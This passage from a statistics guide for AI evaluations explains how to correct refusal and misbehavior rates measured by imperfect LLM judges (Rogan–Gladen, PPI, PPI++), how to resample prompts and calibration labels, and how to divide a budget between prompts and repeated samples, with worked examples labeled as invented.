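Suppose a model refuses a share $\theta$ of the time, and the judge flags a share $f$ of its responses as refusals. The judge catches a real refusal with a probability equal to its sensitivity, Se. Its specificity, Sp, is the probability that it passes a response that isn't a refusal, so it wrongly flags such a response with probability $1-\text{Sp}$. Adding the two kinds of flags gives

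$$f = \text{Se}\,\theta + (1-\text{Sp})(1-\theta) = (1-\text{Sp}) + J\theta, \qquad J = \text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1.$$

The quantity $J$, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags refusals and answers equally often. Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat f + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1}.$$

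A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% has $J = 0.85$. If it flags 10% of responses, the corrected rate is $(0.10 - 0.05)/0.85$, or 5.9%.

| True refusal rate (invented) | Share the judge flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.85% | 85% |
| 5.9% | 10% | 47% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 10% |
| 80% | 73% | 1% |

This judge overstates every rate below one third and understates every rate above it. At a true rate of 1%, false flags on the other 99% of responses far outnumber the correct flags. The errors also make changes harder to detect, because when the true rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the flagged share only rises from 5.85% to 6.7%.

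### How precise the correction is

The tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity too. Suppose people identify 200 responses that aren't refusals, and the judge labels 190 of them correctly. Her estimate of the specificity is 95%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05/200}$, or 1.5 percentage points. If the true refusal rate is 1%, this error is larger than the rate she wants to measure, and having the judge label another million responses wouldn't reduce it. Dividing by $J$ gives an error of 1.8 points in the corrected rate. Reducing that to 0.25 points would take about 10,300 non-refusals identified by people.

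For a rare behavior, she can use people's time better by having them read the flagged responses. The true rate is also

$$\theta = f \times (\text{refusals among flagged}) + (1-f) \times (\text{refusals among unflagged}).$$

In 10,000 samples with a true rate of 1%, this judge flags about 585. If people read a random 200 of the flagged responses and a random 400 of the unflagged ones, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 0.2 percentage points. If they instead labeled 600 random responses without using the judge, it would be 0.4 points. However, people would probably find no missed refusals in the 400 unflagged responses, and that result is compatible with up to 0.7% of all unflagged responses being refusals.

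Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval for the Rogan–Gladen estimate that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. With $n$ judged samples, $m_0$ labeled non-refusals and $m_1$ labeled refusals, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1}\right].$$

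For small samples, the method adds one correct and one incorrect judgment to each group of calibration labels, and about two flags and two passes to the judged samples. It also shifts the interval's center slightly and cuts off any part below 0% or above 100%.

Suppose the 100 refusals in the invented study were flags from this judge, and people labeled 200 non-refusals and 100 refusals. The three terms in the bracket are then 0.90, 2.10 and 0.03 squared points, so most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity. The standard error is 2.0 points, and the adjusted interval runs from 1.3% to 9.7%.

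That interval is still too narrow for 50 prompts with 20 samples each, because the first term treats the 1,000 samples as independent. Replacing it with the square of the clustered standard error (2.55 points) raises the standard error of the corrected rate to 3.5 points.

Lee and colleagues checked their interval in simulations with independent samples, using 1,000 judged responses, 200 calibration labels and a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. Coverage was close to 95% at all 21 true rates they tried. Intervals from the raw flagged share had almost no coverage except at a few true rates.

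They also suggest how to divide the calibration labels. If both error rates are small, the interval is shortest when

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{f}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-\text{Sp}}{1-\text{Se}}}.$$

The tester first labels a small pilot, such as ten responses of each kind, to get rough error rates for this formula. In the invented example, the formula gives a ratio of about 6.4 non-refusals to 1 refusal. With 300 labels, she would take 259 non-refusals and 41 refusals. The standard error for independent samples would be 1.9 points, compared with 2.3 for an even split.

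The judge's sensitivity is hard to estimate because she doesn't know which responses are refusals until someone reads them. At a true rate of 5.9%, people would have to read about 700 random responses to find 41 refusals. If she read only the flagged responses, she would estimate the sensitivity at 100%, because the judge would have flagged every refusal she found. She could use refusals from another model, but she would have to assume that the judge detects both models' refusals equally well.

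Sometimes the judge isn't worth using. Lee and colleagues compared the corrected estimate with one that uses the same number of human labels and no judge. Human labels alone gave lower variance for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes, although GPT-4.1-mini did help on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval. Under their condition, if people label a random sample, a Rogan–Gladen estimate with unlimited output from the invented judge is still worse than human labels alone whenever the true rate is below 7.6%, as it is for many behaviors that safety testers care about.

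### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the flagged share without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label $m$ responses drawn at random from the population under study, and the tester subtracts the judge's average error on them:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \hat f - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j).$$

Here $\hat Y_j$ is the judge's label for response $j$ and $Y_j$ is the human label. Suppose the judge flags 10% of 1,000 responses as refusals. In another 200 responses that people also label, the judge flags 21 (10.5%) and people find 12 (6%). The judge's rate is 4.5 points too high on those 200, so the PPI estimate is 10% − 4.5% = 5.5%.

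A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and gives the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat f - \hat f_{\text{cal}}),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the refusal rate in the human labels and $\hat f_{\text{cal}}$ is the share the judge flags among those same responses. At $\lambda = 0$ this ignores the judge, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is plain PPI. The best value for the invented judge is about 0.44, which gives $6\% + 0.44 \times (10\% - 10.5\%)$, or 5.8%.

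*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variances of these estimators. It proves that, for large samples, PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that for yes-or-no labels no standard estimator is more precise than PPI++ with the best $\lambda$. Its formulas give these standard errors for the invented judge at a true rate of 5.9%, with 200 random calibration labels and 1,000 other judged responses, all from different prompts.

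| Estimator (invented data) | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.2 points |
| PPI | 1.9 points |
| 200 human labels, no judge | 1.7 points |
| PPI++ | 1.3 points |

Plain PPI does worse than ignoring the judge because the judge errs on about 5% of responses, almost as often as the model refuses. The judge's errors therefore vary nearly as much as the refusals. PPI++ is about as precise as using 318 human labels alone, so using the judge saves people from labeling 118 responses.

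Chen and colleagues' simulations used 2,000 responses, with human labels for 1% to 10% of them. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals, because $J$ was only 0.2.

They then used real Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair and a random 10% as calibration labels. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. All three methods had roughly the intended coverage or more, but applying the simple formula to the 41 to 49 human calibration votes alone gives intervals 23 to 26 points wide. The judges, whose $J$ values were between 0.14 and 0.46, therefore seem to have added no precision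 on this task.

### Reusing labels on another model

PPI++ looks more precise, but Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it still works when the calibration labels come from responses with a different true rate. Suppose people labeled responses from an older model that refused 20% of the time. The invented judge would have flagged 22% of them, an average error of 2 points. The new model refuses 1% of the time, and the judge flags 5.85%. Subtracting the old error leaves 3.85%, almost four times the true rate. Rogan–Gladen gives 1%, because it uses the judge's probabilities of flagging a refusal and of flagging a non-refusal, and neither has changed. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations that held the true rate at 50% and varied the rate in the calibration labels from 25% to 75%.

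This advantage disappears if the tester labels a random sample of the new model's responses. It also depends on the judge having the same sensitivity and specificity for both models. If the specificity is 95% on one model and 92% on another, and both refuse 5.9% of the time, correcting both with 95% gives an estimate of 9.2% for the second model. In general, an error of $\delta$ in the specificity shifts the corrected rate by $(1-\theta)\delta/J$, so the shift is larger when the judge is weaker.

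Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go wrong when comparing two models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered math and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, and two other models judged whether each answer was correct. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected estimates.

| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw judge labels | Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | PPI++, separate labels for each model |
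|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |
| Math, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.3 to 6.0) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | +13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The Rogan–Gladen column is easy to explain. If both models get the same sensitivity and specificity, the corrected difference is

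$$\hat\theta_A - \hat\theta_B = \frac{\hat f_A - \hat f_B}{J}.$$

The correction only divides the raw difference by $J$, so it can magnify a wrong estimate but never change its sign. In biology, Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers, so the correction turns a raw difference of $-12.7$ into about $-33$. Its $J$ on Gemma's answers was only 0.09.

Reusing one model's labels for another in PPI++ has the same problem. Fiedler shows that the estimate for the other model is unbiased only if $\lambda = 1/J$, which turns PPI++ into Rogan–Gladen. With separate labels for each model, $\lambda$ shrinks toward zero as the judge gets worse, so the estimate relies more on the human labels. The PPI++ estimate was still too high in biology, by a similar amount with both judges, so the error may come from the particular questions in the calibration set.

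Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and an interval for the difference between the two values. In biology, that interval clearly excluded zero for both judges, so a tester who checked it would have had reason not to share labels. In math it included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a confident difference between two models of almost equal accuracy. An interval that includes zero is therefore weak evidence that sharing labels is safe, especially when the models have similar accuracy.

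Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a more direct check. A tester fits the correction on one system, then labels a small sample from each new system and tests whether the average remaining error is zero. They tried this on five language model configurations, using 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts. The original correction also worked for three of the others, but it gave scores that were 0.31 too high on average for a deliberately unhelpful configuration. The test detected this error.

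Smaller shifts are harder to detect. For the invented judge, the average error over 50 labels has a standard error of 3.2 points, so such a check would reveal a very large shift but would easily miss one of 3 points. A 3-point shift would make the estimate useless for a behavior with a rate of 1%. If the tester can get calibration labels for every model, using PPI++ on each model's own responses is safer.

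### When the judge's errors depend on the prompt

A study with many prompts can have the same problem within a single model, since a judge may classify responses to one template well and responses to another badly. This is sometimes visible in the counts. In the invented study, 29 of the 50 prompts had no flags in 20 samples. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of non-refusals independently on every prompt, a prompt that the model never refused would have no flags only 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$), so we would expect at most about 18 prompts with none. Either the specificity on these prompts is higher than 95%, or the false flags are concentrated on a few of them.

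Errors that are equally likely on every prompt shrink the apparent differences between prompts. The flagged share for a prompt with true rate $p_i$ is $(1-\text{Sp}) + Jp_i$, so the prompt-level variance of the flags is $J^2\tau^2$. With $J = 0.85$, a true variance of 0.03 appears as 0.022. Dividing the estimated variance by $J^2$ corrects for this.

If the judge's error rates differ between prompts, the measured behavior rate can vary between prompts even when the true rate doesn't. Suppose a model refuses each harmful prompt 80% of the time. Half the prompts ask for prose and half ask for a structured data file, in which the model refuses by leaving the answer field empty. The judge detects 95% of the refusals in prose but only 40% of those in data files, and it never mistakes another response for a refusal.

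| Refusal rate (invented) | Prose prompts | Data file prompts | Average | Prompt-level variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Flagged by the judge | 76% | 32% | 54% | 0.048 |
| Corrected with one overall sensitivity (67.5%) | 113% | 47% | 80% | 0.106 |
| Corrected separately for each format | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The raw flags would lead the tester to conclude that asking for a data file cuts refusals by more than half. Their intraclass correlation is about 0.19, but the true value is zero. Correcting with the overall sensitivity fixes the average but more than doubles the false variance, and gives an impossible rate of 113% for prose. So a single confusion matrix (the table of how often the judge gives each label to true refusals and to non-refusals) may be good enough for estimating the overall rate but useless for comparing templates.

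Even the overall rate is correct only if the calibration labels cover both formats in the right proportions. If people had labeled only prose responses, the tester would have divided 54% by 95% and reported 57%. The tester should therefore draw labels from every template in proportion to its share of the samples, or weight them to match.

Lee and colleagues suggest estimating a separate confusion matrix for each group of responses, such as short and long ones, correcting the rate within each group and then combining the results. This works for the model that refuses 80% of the time. At a 10% refusal rate with five templates, 300 random labels would include only about six refusals per template, too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity for each one. PPI is more convenient for the overall rate because the average error over a random sample reflects how often each template occurs. To compare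 templates, she would still need enough labels for each one.

Labels from the same prompt also tend to contain the same judge error. Suppose the errors on non-refusals have an intraclass correlation of 0.3 within prompts. With 20 labels from each of ten prompts, the design effect is 6.7, so the 200 labels are only as informative as about 30 independent ones. The standard error of the specificity rises from 1.5 to 4.0 percentage points. One label from each of 200 prompts would avoid this, and four from each of 50 would be as informative as about 105 independent labels.

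### Resampling prompts and labels together

A tester can include all these sources of error by extending the cluster bootstrap to the calibration labels. For 50 prompts with 20 samples each:

1. Have people label four randomly chosen responses from every prompt.
2. Draw 50 prompts as in the ordinary cluster bootstrap, each with all its judge labels and all its human labels.
3. Estimate the judge's errors again from the human labels in this draw. For Rogan–Gladen these are the sensitivity and specificity, and for PPI the average error.
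4. Compute the corrected rate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 and take the interval from the percentiles, as before.

If several prompts share a request, she should draw whole requests instead of individual prompts. If the calibration labels come from a different set of prompts, she should resample that set separately, because the two sets are independent.

Skipping step 3 understates the standard error. In the earlier example with 300 calibration labels, treating the sensitivity and specificity as known would give a standard error of 3.0 points instead of 3.5. The understatement grows with fewer labels or more prompts. Landesberg and Narayan found that uncertainty in the correction made up more than half of the total variance when only 5% of responses had reference labels. Their bootstrap resamples whole prompts and refits the correction each time. Its intervals had about 95% coverage of GPT-5's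 average verdict, not a human one, because GPT-5 supplied the reference labels.

Some draws may contain no labeled refusals, which leaves the sensitivity undefined. Landesberg and Narayan draw again until there are enough labels. If many draws need to be repeated, there are too few labeled refusals for a Rogan–Gladen interval, and PPI is the better option because it doesn't divide by the number of refusals.

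Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen correction in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, where they estimated how often two reviewers of the same scientific paper make the same criticism. They had 65,704 pairs of criticisms from reviews of 82 papers, too many for people to compare, so GPT-5.4 judged whether the criticisms in each pair were similar. On 164 pairs that people had labeled, it had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. To compute intervals, they resampled whole papers, which play the role of prompts here, 10,000 times. The intervals also account for the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

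The corrected share of similar pairs was 20.9% for two AI reviewers (interval 16.2% to 25.4%) and 5.1% for a human and an AI reviewer (0.3% to 9.0%). The second interval is wide for a study with tens of thousands of pairs, mostly because of the calibration labels. The published percentages are consistent with a calibration set containing 94 dissimilar pairs, of which the judge labeled 91 correctly. The specificity then has a standard error of 1.8 points, which alone would give the corrected rate a margin of about 4 points on either side. One more mistake among those 94 pairs would have lowered the 5.1% estimate by about 1.2 points.

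The gap between 20.9% and 5.1% is too large for this uncertainty to explain. It could still be somewhat exaggerated if the judge more readily calls two criticisms similar when AI reviewers wrote both in the same style. Separate labels for each type of pair could correct for that, but a single specificity can't.

### Negative rates and judges that flag nothing

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is negative whenever the judge flags fewer responses than we would expect from false alarms alone. With a specificity of 95%, 30 flags in 1,000 samples give $(0.03-0.05)/0.85$, or −2.4%. If the specificity was estimated from 200 labeled non-refusals, the upper end of the simple interval is about 1.5%, so a tester could report a rate of 0% with an interval from 0% to 1.5%. As with negative variance estimates, she should keep the −2.4% if she plans to average it with results from other models.

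A very negative estimate means something is wrong with the calibration. If the judge flags none of the 1,000 samples, the estimate is −5.9% and the whole interval lies below zero. Cutting the interval off at zero would leave 0% to 0%, which would falsely suggest certainty. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of non-refusals would almost never pass 1,000 responses in a row, so its specificity on these responses must be higher than in the calibration set. Its sensitivity may have changed too.

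If the judge makes no false alarms, the flagged share is $f = \text{Se}\,\theta$, so dividing an upper bound on $f$ by the sensitivity $\text{Se}$ gives an upper bound on the true rate $\theta$. With no flags in 100 independent samples, the upper end of the Wilson interval for $f$ is 3.7%.

| Sensitivity of the judge | Upper bound on the true rate after 0 flags in 100 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 22% | 17% |
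| 6.3% | 59% |
| 0% | 100% |

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a real case close to the bottom row of the table, involving a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders over several turns. An automatic gate flagged none of 100 conversations, but people who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects. In an earlier batch, the gate had caught two of nine recurring problems, or 22%, with an interval from 6.3% to 54.7%. These figures count problems instead of conversations, so they are only a rough guide to the sensitivity in the table.

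The Rogan–Gladen correction breaks down when the flagged share is zero and the judge's sensitivity could also be zero. If a judge is known to catch 90% of defects, a flagged share of zero is evidence that the true rate is low. But if a judge has caught none of 23 known defects, its sensitivity may be zero. It would then flag nothing whether the true rate was 1% or 100%, so running it on more conversations would not help.

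The gate missed the defects because its developers had set it to fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A language model also scored every conversation and noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220, but the gate never used those scores or notes. A correction therefore needs the sensitivity of the whole process that produces the count. If a tester measures how well a language model spots refusals, but then counts only the cases that also trigger a second rule, she has measured the wrong sensitivity.

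Before trusting a zero, she can insert known refusals in each template and check that they show up in the final count. She can also have people read a random sample of the unflagged responses, which gives a bound that doesn't depend on the judge.

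## How many prompts and how many samples per prompt

A tester with a limited budget has to divide it between new prompts and repeated samples of existing ones. The best division depends on how much of the budget a new prompt uses, how much the rates vary between prompts, and what she wants to estimate.

### Spreading 1,000 samples

Suppose she can afford $N$ samples and takes $k$ from each prompt. She then has $N/k$ prompts, and the variance formula for a population of prompts becomes

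$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{k\tau^2 + W}{N},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the prompt-level variance and $W$ the sample-level variance. Raising $k$ only makes this larger. If prompts are free, one sample from each of $N$ prompts therefore gives the most precise average.

In the invented study, $\tau^2$ is 0.03 and $W$ is 0.06.

| Prompts × samples (invented) | Standard error of the rate | Standard error of the estimated prompt-level variance |
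|---|---|---|
| 10 × 100 | 5.5 points | 0.026 |
| 50 × 20 | 2.6 points | 0.012 |
| 200 × 5 | 1.4 points | 0.008 |
| 500 × 2 | 1.1 points | 0.007 |
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.95 points | No estimate possible |

With one sample per prompt, she can't separate the variance between prompts from the variance within them, or get a useful estimate of the rate for each prompt. Two samples per prompt are enough to separate the variances, and they make her estimate of the average rate only slightly less precise. Sampling 500 prompts twice each gives a better estimate of the variance between prompts than sampling 50 prompts 20 times each, because 50 prompts are a small sample of a skewed distribution.

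Estimating the rate for an individual prompt takes far more samples per prompt than estimating the average over many prompts. Even with 20 samples, the estimate for a prompt with a 10% rate has a standard error of 6.7 points. Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, because for Llama 3.1 8B one sample matched the majority label of 20 samples on only 92.5% of prompts, and three samples matched it on 95%. This advice is about classifying each prompt, so it doesn't contradict the table. A single sample often misrepresents its prompt, but these errors cancel in the average.

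*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports diminishing returns beyond about 20 to 50 samples per prompt and suggests stopping when the estimates stabilize. But this rule can stop sampling too early when the estimate is zero, because a prompt with a 1% event rate produces no events in 50 samples 61% of the time.

### When a new prompt costs more than another sample

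New prompts are rarely free. Someone has to write them and check that they still make the intended request. Let $c_1$ be the cost of a new prompt and $c_2$ the cost of one sample, including the judge's label. With $m$ prompts, the total cost is $m(c_1 + kc_2)$, and the variance is $(\tau^2 + W/k)/m$. Multiplying the two cancels $m$:

$$\text{cost} \times \text{variance} = \tau^2c_1 + Wc_2 + \tau^2c_2k + \frac{Wc_1}{k}.$$

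The first two terms don't depend on $k$. The third grows with $k$ and the fourth shrinks, and the sum is smallest when they are equal. Because $W/\tau^2 = (1-\rho)/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, this happens at

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{c_1}{c_2}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

Suppose a prompt costs $1 and a sample costs 2 cents, a ratio of 50. With $\rho = 1/3$, the best number of samples per prompt is $k = \sqrt{50 \times 2} = 10$. A standard error of one percentage point means a variance of 0.0001, which requires $(0.03 + 0.06/10)/0.0001 = 360$ prompts. The prompts cost $360 and the 3,600 samples cost $72.

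She only needs to get $k$ roughly right. Taking five or 20 samples per prompt would raise the total cost of reaching the same precision by only 7%, while taking one or 100 would more than double it.

The intraclass correlation has a larger effect on the number of prompts than on the number of samples from each.

| Intraclass correlation (invented; 10% average rate) | Best samples per prompt | Prompts for a one-point standard error |
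|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 31 | 73 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 129 |
| 1/3 | 10 | 360 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 600 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 855 |

If she plans for 0.1 and the truth is 1/3, her 129 prompts with 21 samples each will give a standard error of 1.6 points. Taking 21 samples per prompt is close enough to the best number, but she has too few prompts.

Miller's simpler rule for $k$ is to resample until $W/k$ is much smaller than $\tau^2$. In his example, the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which also gives an intraclass correlation of 1/3. Compared with one sample per question, two samples cut the variance by a third, four by half, six by five ninths, and unlimited samples by two thirds. The rule works well for a benchmark with a fixed number of questions, because it shows when further resampling stops helping. But it doesn't account for prices, so a tester can't use it to decide whether the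 money would be better spent on new prompts.

### Running a pilot

She needs $\rho$ to plan the study, and a pilot can supply it. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a pilot of 100 randomly chosen questions with ten runs each, whose variances go into Miller's rule. For a refusal study, the steps are:

1. Draw the pilot prompts from the same population as the main study, and take at least two samples from each.
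2. Estimate $\tau^2$ and $W$ with the subtraction estimator.
3. Compute $k$ from the costs, and then $m = (\hat\tau^2 + \hat W/k)/\text{SE}^2$ for the standard error she wants.

Small pilots estimate $\tau^2$ imprecisely. With 30 prompts and five samples each, the standard error in the invented study is about 0.02, two thirds of the true value. One standard error in either direction changes the planned number of prompts from 360 to roughly 180 or 540. With 100 pilot prompts, the range narrows to about 260 to 460. The errors are also asymmetric. About 5% of prompts in the invented population have rates above 50%, and roughly one in five 30-prompt pilots would include none of them. After such a pilot, the researcher will usually plan too small a study.

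As a precaution, she can resample the pilot prompts many times, compute the required $m$ each time and plan for the 80th percentile. But resampling can't add high-rate prompts that the pilot missed, so it is safer to run the main study in two stages. She might run 200 prompts, estimate the variances again and decide how many more to add. If she drew the pilot prompts at random and didn't change or drop any after seeing the results, she can include them in the final estimate.

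*SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a proposed minimum standard for evaluating language models in software engineering, recommends sampling until the estimate reaches a target precision or the budget runs out. When a behavior such as refusal is uncommon, this rule tends to bias the estimated rate downward. A batch with few refusals by chance lowers both the estimated rate and its estimated variance, so a tester who checks after every batch is more likely to stop when her estimate is too low. Setting a minimum number of prompts and checking only once or twice keeps this bias small.

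*Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) starts with 64 repeated trials of a benchmark and uses the standard deviation of the scores to set the final number of trials. That plan suits a fixed list of questions, but a claim about new prompts requires new prompts at each additional stage.

### What published budget studies found

Messing projected the standard errors of 360 possible designs for labeling the AILuminate safety responses and compared them with the number of judge calls each design required. The starting design had one judge label each of the 141 items once, using one wording of its instructions.

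| Design for 141 items | Relative cost | Reduction in standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1 judge, 1 repeat | 1 | — |
| 3 wordings, 3 judges, 1 repeat | 9 | 49% |
| 5 wordings, 3 judges, 8 repeats | 120 | About 5% more |

The repeats add so little because the variance they reduce mostly averages out without them. Using the ninefold budget only for more items, with a single judge and wording, would also have helped little. By Messing's variance shares, it would cut the standard error by only about 12% to 15%, because most of the remaining error comes from that judge and wording.

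These are projections from a fitted formula that treats the judges as a sample of those a tester might have used. They count only calls to the judges, so they understate what a new item requires, which includes a new prompt and a new response from the tested model.

His MMLU experiment tested the planning method on real answers, with no judge involved. At each budget, he compared three ways to spend the calls:

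- asking each question three times with one wording
- asking as many questions as possible once, with one wording
- following a plan based on a 30-question pilot

The plan added questions until it had used all 170 that remained, then added wordings. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the plan's. At large budgets, the plan also had about half the error of the second strategy, which stopped improving once the questions ran out. Until then, both used their calls on new questions, so the experiment supports taking one sample per prompt while new prompts are available. It is weaker evidence for adding wordings when a tester can still get more questions.

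In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) asked how many random prompt formats it takes to estimate a benchmark score reliably. They ran five models on MMLU, GPQA-Diamond and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. For the two multiple-choice benchmarks, each resampling drew a new combination of instruction wording, answer order, answer labels and separators. They call a number of resamplings reliable if the average score has at least a 90% chance of falling within one point of the average over all formats, and if the variance of the scores meets the same condition. To find that number, they ran Llama 3.3 70B as a reference model with 100 resamplings and checked how far the averages of smaller subsets fell from the average of all 100.

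They found no single number of resamplings that suits every model and benchmark. Their published variances between resamplings run from below 0.0001 to 0.0051. By the normal approximation, a variance of 0.0003 requires about 8 resamplings, 0.0010 requires 27 and 0.0051 requires 138. Their method couldn't have returned 138, because it compares subsets of only 100 runs with the average of all 100, and the full set matches that average exactly.

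The choice of reference model therefore matters. Lior and colleagues found that the smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave a safe upper bound for Llama 3.3 70B. But on each benchmark, the variances of the five main models differed by more than a factor of ten, so a number of resamplings chosen using a stable reference model could be far too low for an unstable model.

Lior and colleagues' number also accounts only for variation across formats, because they used the same 198 GPQA-Diamond questions in every resampling. At 40% accuracy, the choice of those questions could contribute a standard error of up to 3.5 points to an estimate of accuracy on similar questions, however many formats they tried.

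### Comparing two models on the same prompts

If two models answer the same prompts, part of the prompt-level variance cancels. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be their rates on a random prompt, with $k$ samples from each model. The difference between the observed rates varies because $p_A - p_B$ differs between prompts and because the samples are random. The two models' samples are independent once the prompt is fixed, so the average difference over $m$ prompts has variance

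$$\frac{1}{m}\left[\tau_A^2 + \tau_B^2 - 2\,\text{Cov}(p_A,p_B) + \frac{W_A+W_B}{k}\right].$$

The covariance term would be zero if each model had separate prompts. Miller calls the variance reduction from pairing "free" because it needs no extra data when both models have already answered the same prompts. The tester only computes the difference between the models on each prompt and uses the spread of those differences for the standard error. If several prompts share a request, the tester treats the request as the cluster and adds up its differences before calculating the standard error.

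Pairing can greatly reduce the number of prompts she needs. Suppose both models have average refusal rates near 10%, with the variances of the invented study, and she wants to detect a true difference of two points. Power is the probability that a study detects a real difference of a given size. For 80% power with a 95% interval, the difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. If the models' per-prompt rates have a correlation of 0.8, the bracket with ten samples per prompt is $0.06 - 0.048 + 0.012 = 0.024$, and she needs

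$$m = \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.024}{0.02^2} \approx 470 \text{ prompts}.$$

| Correlation between the models' per-prompt rates (invented) | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 290 |
| 0.8 | 470 |
| 0.5 | 820 |
| Separate prompts for each model | 1,410 per model |

Two versions of one model plausibly have a high correlation. Models from different developers may refuse quite different requests, and pairing helps less when they do.

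Wang measured how much pairing helps on correctness benchmarks, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, models at 50% accuracy need a gap of 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison with one answer per question. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

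The combination works so well because pairing removes most of the variance between questions, leaving mostly sampling noise, which averaging reduces. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from sampling. Repeated samples therefore help more in a paired comparison than in a study of one model. In the invented comparison, where a prompt again costs as much as 50 samples, the best number of samples per prompt from each model rises from ten to about 16.

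Wang also offers a rule of thumb that, with one answer per question, the paired standard error of the difference is about equal to the simple standard error of one model's score. In the invented study with 1,000 prompts and a correlation of 0.8, the rule gives 0.95 points, but the correct value is 1.15. His data don't include refusals or misbehavior, and he didn't account for clusters of related questions, so a tester should compute the paired error from her own results.

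Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* describes a different planning target, in which testers choose the numbers of items and raters to reach a stated reliability, meaning the share of variance that reflects differences between the models. This target suits comparing models on a leaderboard better than estimating a single behavior rate, because adding a very different model can raise the reliability without making the estimate of any model's own rate more precise.

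### Choosing risky prompts for rare behaviors

Random prompts are inefficient for finding rare behaviors. Suppose a classifier marks 2% of users' prompts as high risk. A model misbehaves on 4% of samples from these prompts and on 0.02% of samples from the rest, for an average of 0.1%. The tester can run at most 10,000 prompts with one sample each.

| High-risk prompts among 10,000 (invented) | Expected events | Raw rate | Standard error of the reweighted rate |
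|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (random draw) | 10 | 0.1% | 0.032 points |
| 2,200 | 90 | 0.9% | 0.018 points |
| 5,000 | 201 | 2.0% | 0.020 points |
| 10,000 | 400 | 4.0% | No estimate possible |

Oversampling high-risk prompts produces many more events to study, but the raw rate then describes the tester's selection. To recover the average for users, she weights each group's observed rate $\hat\theta_h$ by the group's share $w_h$ of the population:

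$$\hat\theta = \sum_h w_h\hat\theta_h.$$

In the third row, this gives $0.02 \times 4\% + 0.98 \times 0.02\% = 0.1\%$. For groups of known size, the standard error is smallest when the number of prompts from each group is proportional to $w_h$ times the standard deviation of its labels. Here, 78% of the prompts should come from the low-risk group, even though it produces fewer than two of the 90 events. This group has 98% of the weight, so a small error in its rate can have a large effect on the overall estimate.

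With so few events in the low-risk group, a normal interval is unreliable. If she draws 5,000 low-risk prompts, she will see no events about 37% of the time. When that happens, she should add an upper bound for that group, which is 0.06%. The high-risk group contributes 0.08 points to the average, so the total could be as high as about 0.14%.

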